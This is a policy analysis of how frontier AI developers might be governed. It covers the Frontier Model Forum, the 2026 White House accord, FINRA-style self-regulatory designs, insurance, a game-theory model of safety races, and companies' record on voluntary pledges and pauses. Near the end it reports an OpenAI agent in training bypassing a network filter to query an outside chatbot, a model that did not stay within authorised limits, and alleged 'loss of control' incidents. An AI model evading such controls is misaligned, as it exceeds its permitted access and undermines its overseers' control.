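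The companies have a safety reason to do this work, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. They also have a strong commercial reason, as US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The case therefore shows that fierce rivals can share sensitive information about a common opponent, but it is weaker evidence that a company would warn its rivals of an embarrassing failure of its own. No member appears to have said publicly that it delayed or altered a model because of a warning received through the Forum. This could have happened in private, but outsiders can't give the Forum credit for it.

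The Forum cannot make a developer join, order a member to run a test, inspect its records or stop a release. Members could stop working with a company in the group, but that company could still sell its models.

Three of the founders are already planning a more ambitious standards body. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' organisation, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Stan notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Without legal backing, the new body could use FINRA's methods but could not bar a company from the market.

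### The White House accord

News reports have used two names for the single document that the companies signed on 29 September. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

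Each company made four commitments:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An empowered internal team. Separate staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
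3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the whole arrangement and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The design resembles how large companies check their accounts, with several groups each looking for what the others missed. It also covers training, so it could catch an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Pielemeier and colleagues found that his own policy essay had not mentioned external audits. He therefore accepted more in the accord than he had offered.

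The commitments leave a lot to each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. Companies can choose their own auditors, as Londoño notes, which lets them hire people who understand their systems but also lets them avoid strict auditors. PYMNTS reports that the companies face no penalties and need not publish audit results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, though the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They also accepted in the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

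Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force met the six companies to set dates. By 31 December, each company is due to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, according to CNA, each should have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

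On this timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due. Each company's standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones, an auditor can report whether a company follows its own rules but has no shared measure of whether those rules are good enough. Whether companies keep promises like these is a separate question that predates the accord.

### When a broken promise is deception

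The accord is not legally enforceable, but a company that breaks a public promise may still be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Londoño sees this as a way to hold the signatories to their promises.

Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks the safety controls on every model it sells, then quietly sells one that no auditor has seen. Under a policy statement it adopted in 1983, the FTC would ask whether the claim was likely to mislead customers who were behaving reasonably, and whether it was likely to affect their choices. The agency would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This arrangement appeals to people who distrust regulators because the company writes the rule and the government only enforces it.

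However, a company that promises little is unlikely to be sued for breaking its promises, and the threat of a lawsuit gives its lawyers a reason to keep every promise vague. It would be hard to prove that controls were not "robust", or that a company did not "aim to" hold a meeting. The test also concerns customers, and someone who buys a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not have chosen it for the developer's precautions against biological weapons. The people such a weapon would harm may never have been customers.

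The FTC would also have to discover the breach, which is difficult when audits can stay secret. Even then it would usually act after the model was on sale. A first case typically ends in an order to stop the deception, and the company faces civil penalties if it violates the order. The agency cannot use this power to require a safety test the company never promised.

Liability for damage could cover some cases the FTC would miss, because a victim would not need to show that the company had broken a promise. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang, who dismissed his colleagues' fears as a "distraction", still said AI companies should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents do. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent accidents, at least those small enough for them to pay for.

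### Independent certification

Critics also object that under self-regulation no independent body certifies that the safeguards work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) offers some evidence on this. It assesses the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they are answering requests, and finds that major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial use. This helps the case for the developers, since companies already run many of the tools a regulator would need.

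But the rating measures only whether the technology exists, not whether an outsider could rely on the result. Ansari finds that the technology is ready only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capability. A company that wanted to cheat could, for example, lie about which model it was running. The ratings are also one researcher's judgments, although a second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two.

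Ansari considers the tools in four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between countries, industry self-regulation, and control through cloud providers and other marketplaces. Any ranking of these settings depends heavily on how one defines them. If "self-regulation" means that only developers check themselves, it lacks independent certification by definition and will do badly on verification however careful the companies are.

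Developers could set up something better without a regulator. They could agree on published criteria, pay into a common fund for certifiers, and have assessors assigned at random, an idea Anthropic has put forward in its own proposals for regulation. The accord has outside auditors but no common criteria or random assignment. A scheme with all three features would answer much of the objection about independence. But a developer that failed its assessment could still leave the scheme and keep selling, unless enough customers or insurers refused to deal with it.

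## The case for an industry body under government supervision

A developer can leave a voluntary scheme as soon as its rules become inconvenient. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is meant to prevent this while leaving most of the work with the industry. It is a private rule-making body that the law requires companies to join and that a government agency can overrule. Supporters want it to combine the developers' knowledge with the state's power to compel. The United States has regulated stockbrokers this way since the 1930s, and Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

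### How FINRA works

Nearly everyone who proposes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI has in mind FINRA, the SRO for US brokers. Its powers are easiest to follow through the example of one firm, such as a small brokerage opening in Ohio.

Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a brokerage that FINRA expels loses its business. Brokers have no rival body with gentler rules to join instead. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, the legal researcher Mark Thomas (2026) contrasts this with the stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organizations (SROs). A company that lists its shares can choose among exchanges, and so among rulebooks.

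The industry also has to fund the body that oversees it. Industry fees cover FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. That budget is almost as large as that of FINRA's supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA's staff draft the rules and its board approves them. The board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. Major rules then go to the SEC, which takes public comments and often decides within a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also delete a FINRA rule or add one of its own.

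FINRA's examiners inspect brokerages and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If FINRA ignores a violation, the SEC can bring its own case.

FINRA therefore writes the rules, checks compliance and makes most of the decisions, but the SEC can step in at each stage.

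### Adapting the design to AI

Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, published one design for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI in April 2026 and another in July. In the April design, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an SRO. The agency would appoint the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and the developers would pay for everything. The rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous behaviour by autonomous AI. They would not cover copyright or job losses.

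Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, changed much of this three months later, largely to limit the power of the biggest members. Companies would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing one, so a governor would need support from more than one firm. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The supervising agency would decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members would be tempted to choose a definition that suited them. At first, the definition would cover any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, and the providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much influence over the budget.

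Thomas also gave up on a wholly new agency, which could take years to set up. He would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department.

The July design also addresses the risk that an SRO under no pressure would write only the minimum its statute required. Thomas would let the agency ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's answer was inadequate. Inspectors would examine each developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests.

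The SRO could pay its engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas considers the going rate. No government department would match that. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on tests. An officer would then have a professional reason to refuse if a chief executive pressed them to sign off.

Rules made by a body modeled on FINRA would also be public. The administration has not published its own framework for testing models. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

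### The plans of Hassabis, Google and Bessent

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

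At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and might also look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

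Developers could decline the review until it became compulsory. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the process had proved effective, or what would happen if a developer disputed its result. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the SRO proposals for AI.

Google had published its own version, called "FARO", in June. Hassabis works for the same group, but he wants a test before each release, while Google would rely on self-certification and yearly audits. Both plans would apply the rules to foreign models. Thomas reports that Google's long-term aim is a system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the approvals of the others.

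The plan linked to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came from inside the government, but it is the one the public knows least about. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-driven hacking, would join the AI companies in setting the standards. In July, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it.

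It seems to have gone no further. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had each spoken to Trump against an industry-funded regulator, although Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. They were concerned about who would sit on it and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set up such a body. The report concerns Hassabis's version, so it doesn't prove that Trump rejected Bessent's, but the two were similar enough that the refusal probably covered both.

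Bessent has since taken a harder tone towards the companies. He told a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. An SRO with an independent majority would not necessarily conflict with that, but the remark does not sound like support for an industry body.

As of early December 2026, the administration appears to have neither published the Bessent plan nor issued an order to carry it out. The plan could still be revived. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the federal government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force's head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience supervising FINRA.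 Trump told CBS that he was not against guardrails provided they did not leave the United States second to China, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a Chinese-language report from November. Meanwhile, the three companies whose power Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk feared are planning their own, unsupervised standards authority.

### Licensed auditors and compulsory insurance

The state could also combine private expertise with public power without an SRO, by licensing private evaluators and requiring developers to hire one. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version called "regulatory markets". The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. Private evaluators then compete to find the best way to achieve them, and a developer can't release a model until a licensed evaluator approves it.

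Developers may look for the most lenient evaluator, so the government has to check the evaluators. Thomas argues that it could do this only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate the evaluators' work. This seems a little too strong. The government could repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests, much as a tax authority deters a good deal of cheating by auditing a small share of returns. But it would need experts able to run the tests, and frontier developers release far fewer models than taxpayers file returns, so a small sample might miss the model that mattered.

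California has tried a voluntary form of licensing with SB 813, which was still a bill when Thomas described it in April and which the governor reportedly signed in September. In the April version, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", and a developer that passed their checks would gain some protection in court. Thomas objects that developers would have no direct part in setting the standards and could stay out of the scheme.

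Protection from lawsuits, the reward for taking part, is valuable only to a company that fears them. Thomas points out in the same article that a developer may discount a catastrophe because it would be bankrupt long before it had paid the victims, so the incentive is weakest for the worst accidents. Offering this protection is also politically awkward, because Bessent has said that the federal government will not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026).

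A related proposal is meant to make companies police one another. Developers would gain legal protection by joining one of several certified private bodies, but all of a body's members could lose that protection if the body lost its certificate because of one member's safety failure. Careful companies would then avoid bodies that admitted careless ones. Thomas doubts this would work in bodies with only a few members, where peer pressure would be weak.

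Compulsory insurance gives the job of checking models to insurers, who stand to lose money if a model causes harm. A developer would need insurance before it could sell a model, so the insurer could in effect set the safety rules by requiring certain tests, charging more for a risky design or refusing to cover it.

Relying on insurers to check AI models works badly when the possible damage is larger than any insurer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million expects to pay only $50,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on checking the model. That limit is realistic, since Thomas gives $500 million as the limit of the policies provided by the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers. A single airliner may carry more cover, and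 the government provides further nuclear insurance because private companies cannot bear the risk.

Insurers might do better with smaller and more frequent accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, but their record in cybersecurity is modest. After years of failure, they have recently reduced their customers' risks, mainly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates and two-step login, and no equally familiar list of precautions exists for frontier models.

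### A dangerous score a week before launch

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to release a model, a test shows that the model scores above the threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. The company's managers believe their safeguards are good enough, and a rival is about to release a similar model. The table compares a regulator with the powers in Anthropic's draft bill, a voluntary body like the Frontier Model Forum, and an SRO of the kind Thomas describes.

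| | Regulator | Voluntary body | SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the score | An outside evaluator, then the Commerce Department | The developer, and other members if it tells them | The SRO, which must receive further test results before release |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the department's request | The developer | The SRO, with appeals to the agency and the courts |
| How fast | Possibly too late for the launch | The same day | The launch waits until the tests are complete |
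| If the developer refuses | It defies a court order | It may lose its membership | It faces fines and suspension of the model |

The regulator would have little time. Under the draft bill that Baker Botts describes, a registered evaluator has 72 hours to report an imminent risk. If the evaluator sees the score on Monday, the Commerce Department may not hear of it until Thursday, and then has one or two working days and a weekend to get a ruling from a judge before the model goes on sale the following Monday. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A high test score might not be enough, especially if the company's lawyers can point to safeguards.

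A voluntary body could act faster, but only on the developer. Its staff might call the managers on Monday afternoon and persuade them to delay. Under the members' agreement to share news of worrying capabilities, the company could also warn its rival, which may find the same problem in its own model. But the managers know that the rival could launch anyway. If the managers go ahead, the body can do little more than criticise or expel the company. The voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409 would not help either, because it covers only cyber capabilities.

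In an example from Thomas's April article, a model's high score triggers a rule of the self-regulatory organization (SRO) requiring the developer to complete extra tests and submit the results. If the results are bad, the developer must improve the safeguards or withhold the model. Its rival must follow the same rule, so neither company gains by skipping the tests. If the developer launches anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. Thomas's July design would instead leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the government agency, while the SRO would order further tests or closer monitoring.

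If nobody decides in time, the developer can launch under the draft bill or the voluntary body but has to wait under the SRO's rule, which accounts for much of the difference between them. A regulator could have the same advantage as the SRO if Congress gave it a licensing power like the one in Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan. The example therefore favours a rule that blocks a launch automatically over one that needs a new decision to block it, whoever writes the rule.

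### What FINRA had behind it

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Graham Steele (2026) doubts that finance offers much support for self-regulation of AI, arguing that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The order of events in finance supports him. Congress passed laws against securities fraud in 1933 and 1934 and created the SEC to enforce them. It did not provide for the national brokers' association that later became FINRA until 1938. If FINRA misses something, the SEC has its own investigators and a large body of law to use. CAISI has never had the power to fine anyone, whereas the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during Clayton's time as chairman, which led to over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Financial Express.

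Thomas proposes a statute that would create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) and a public supervisor together, and the supervisor could act against a developer directly. This answers, in principle, the objection that an SRO would replace public oversight. But the SRO might hire its engineers, at million-dollar salaries, within a year while the agency was still recruiting, and an agency that can't follow the SRO's technical arguments will tend to approve what the SRO submits.

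Supervising AI developers is also harder than supervising brokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy researchers, points out that no FINRA examination has produced a national-security secret. A body with early access to every frontier model would produce them regularly and become a prime target for spies. FINRA's examiners can also check a firm's accounts against settled rules, while there is no settled science of testing frontier models. The article proposes that money from neutral sources should pay for the people who define "safe", and that industry money should pay only for the shared testing equipment. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas separates the funding this way.

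A government regulator would face these difficulties too, but they mean that FINRA's design would have to be adapted for AI.

### A dozen members

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas expects an AI version to have about a dozen, each with great political influence, and he accepts that this concentrates power.

The number of firms matters most for punishment. If FINRA bars one brokerage, its customers find another and the market is barely affected. If an AI SRO barred one of the three or four leading developers, hospitals, banks and the government itself might lose a system they used every day. Everyone, including the developer, would know this, so the threat of a ban would not be very credible. The SRO would have to rely mostly on smaller penalties, such as extra tests or the suspension of one model.

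With twelve members and simple majority voting, seven companies acting together could fill every industry seat on the board. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk's concern about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is therefore reasonable, although those three companies would need allies. Thomas's main protection is the independent majority. Each new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents, so the industry could block candidates it merely dislikes as well as those it does not respect.

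Thomas replies that a small membership has advantages. A frontier developer can't hide among eleven others the way Bernie Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, hid among thousands of brokers. An agency could read every rule such a small SRO proposed and follow every important case. Thomas also thinks that large companies have less reason to use safety rules against small competitors, because the billions of dollars it costs to train a model already keep most of them out. That argument will weaken if capable models become cheaper. Eastland and Cook reported that Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released a model in July that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

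Foreign developers raise a further problem, because Thomas would make them follow the rules without giving them a vote. He compares them to foreign companies that list their shares in New York under rules they did not write. The SRO could enforce its rules by forbidding American cloud providers to offer a foreign model that had not passed its tests. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that deployed the model in the United States would have to pay for the tests. A determined individual could still download an untested model, so the rules would bind businesses much more than hobbyists.

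### The limits on private rule-making

American courts do not allow Congress to give a private body the power to make law on its own, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours that bound the rest of the industry. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission approved them. The Court upheld that law in 1940 because the commission had the final decision.

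A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that proposes rules for an agency to approve resembles the arrangement of 1940. The remaining question is how much control the agency needs. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down the new horse-racing authority because its supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission, could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. For this reason, Thomas would let the supervisor edit the SRO's rules, but only on certain subjects, so that it did not take over the drafting.

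It is less certain that a private body can legally enforce the rules. In 2024, the same appeals court accepted the revised system for making horse-racing rules but objected to letting a private authority enforce them, while other appeals courts saw no problem. The Supreme Court sent the horse-racing cases back for reconsideration in 2025. Another court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

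An AI SRO would most want to act alone in an emergency, for example to suspend a dangerous model on the day of its release, which is also when acting alone is legally riskiest. Thomas's July design leaves most suspensions to the agency, so it is more likely to survive a court challenge. But the agency would then need staff on duty who could understand the case and sign the order within hours.

### Why not build a better regulator?

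Thomas concedes that in theory Congress could give an ordinary regulator all the advantages of a self-regulatory organization. It could let the agency pay market salaries, collect fees from the industry, change rules quickly and seat industry experts on its technical committees. He says Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination and is not going to let civil servants earn $1 million. He also hopes a board the president can't dismiss would give some protection from political pressure.

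He is probably right about the salaries. But Congress has already given one government agency some freedom over funding and pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. An AI regulator with the same freedoms could not outbid OpenAI for the best engineers, but it might hire enough good ones to check the work of others. An SRO would have a much smaller advantage over that kind of regulator than over a typical government department.

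Either institution would need a new law, and Crowell & Moring observed after the election that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Thomas suggests that the president could begin without one by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the developers and shield it from antitrust claims. The developers would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. A developer could refuse to follow the approved version, but federal agencies would then not buy its AI.

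## Do competing developers keep safety promises without enforcement?

The White House accord, the Frontier Model Forum and any agreement the president might sponsor without a new law all rely on developers keeping promises that nobody can enforce. A simple game shows when a firm that cared only about its own payoff would keep such promises. Real firms have other motives too, so their record since 2023 matters more, but the game helps interpret that record.

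### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to take care with their next model or rush it out. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

| Payoff to one firm | Its rival takes care | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes care | 3 | 0 |
| The firm rushes | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gets one more point by rushing (4 instead of 3 if the rival takes care, 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes). So both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to take care doesn't change the outcome by itself, because a firm still gains a point by breaking it.

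If an enforcer catches a rushing firm with probability q and fines it p, rushing gains the firm 1 but costs it q × p on average. The firm therefore does better by taking care only if q × p is greater than 1. The fine must exceed 2 if the enforcer catches half of all offenders, and 10 if it catches one in ten. A fine of 10 is two and a half times the most a firm can earn in this game. An enforcer that rarely catches offenders can't make up for it with large fines, because at some point the firm can't pay them.

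Fear of a shared disaster changes the game differently. Suppose the risk of an accident, and of the public backlash that Bhardwaj describes, lowers the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 2. A firm then does best by taking care if its rival is careful, since 3 is more than 2, but by rushing if its rival rushes, since 1 is more than 0. Mutual care and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, because neither firm gains by switching alone.

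Which of the two outcomes the firms reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a firm thinks its rival will take care with probability x, then taking care earns it 3x on average and rushing earns it 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. Taking care is the better choice if x is more than 50%. Even a weak enforcer helps here. An expected penalty of 0.5 for rushing is too small to stop anyone in the prisoner's dilemma, but when the disaster is shared, it lowers that threshold to 25%.

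Leaving safety to the developers therefore works only if the fear of a shared disaster outweighs the gain from rushing alone, and each firm can see that its rivals are taking care. If both conditions hold, voluntary promises are useful because firms learn from them what to expect of each other. Supporters of a regulator can assume worse motives, but the regulator has to catch offenders often and punish them heavily. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would have to do the same. Its inspectors might catch more offenders, but it could hardly threaten a leading developer with a ban.

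However, developers release models year after year, so the game repeats. A firm that rushes gains 1 now, but it loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by rushing from then on. That threat can keep both firms careful without an enforcer, but only if the rival notices the rushing. It also fails if a firm expects to get so far ahead that later rounds won't matter.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model an AI race in which several teams can trade safety for speed. They find that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. Better information about each other's capabilities can too, perhaps because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. Firms that want to reassure one another should therefore share evidence of their safety precautions rather than their models' capabilities. In *To Regulate or Not*,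 Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add repeated rounds and a chance of being caught cutting corners, and find that the need for regulation depends on how soon somebody can win.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had met each indicator. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

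The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% in this area, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The score for securing model weights probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The researchers counted only what companies had published, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it protects its weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. But other scores are too generous. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, includes companies that passed automatically because they make no models that generate either.

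Only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, while nine could show that they shared information with other companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. We can't tell from these scores whether the Forum improved its members' behaviour or whether careful companies were more likely to join.

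At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) found that eight of the 20 signatories had published none. This is a poor result, because publishing a document is about the easiest safety promise a company can keep.

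Twelve companies did publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores.

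Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But rivals have to rely on those documents, and the wording offers little assurance. Most of the companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Some have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so one developer's lower standard can give others a reason to lower theirs.

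### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework, withdrew its most demanding promise a few months later, which was to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

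Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A firm in the prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way, but Anthropic had advertised its willingness to behave differently. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on testing before release.

He also writes that competition left Anthropic no choice. That goes too far, because a company that wants to move faster for its own reasons can always point to its rivals. Still, Anthropic's rivals were certainly close. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had released leading models within an hour of each other, as Transformer's *Going in blind* (2026) reported. Neither company could rule out that its model had reached one of the company's own danger thresholds. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its model as if it had reached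 the threshold for hacking. Anthropic, whose model had become too capable for some of its tests, relied partly on a survey of 16 employees to judge one of the thresholds.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Even if the state caught every breach, a fine of that size would deter only a developer that expected to gain less than $1 million by breaking its promises.

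Enforcement can also lead a company to promise less, as it can under the law on deceptive claims. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists, among the complaints of Anthropic critic Nathan Calvin, that the company was the first developer to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which places no binding requirements on models it uses internally. A law that sets the content of the promise would avoid this problem, but the government would have to know what to require.

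### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

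OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

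In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

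No law required any of this, and it must have cost both companies money. So developers do sometimes hold back without being forced to. Amodei also lists expensive decisions, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly.

But a firm can have selfish reasons to hold back a model even if its rivals do nothing. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that ignores the limits they set, and its developer could face lawsuits over what it does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI might well have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had been the only AI company.

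Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test of restraint under competition, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered it. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit third-party evaluator, had found earlier in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks could catch up with last year's pace in another six. Anthropic did not stop completely, and released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*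 (2026).

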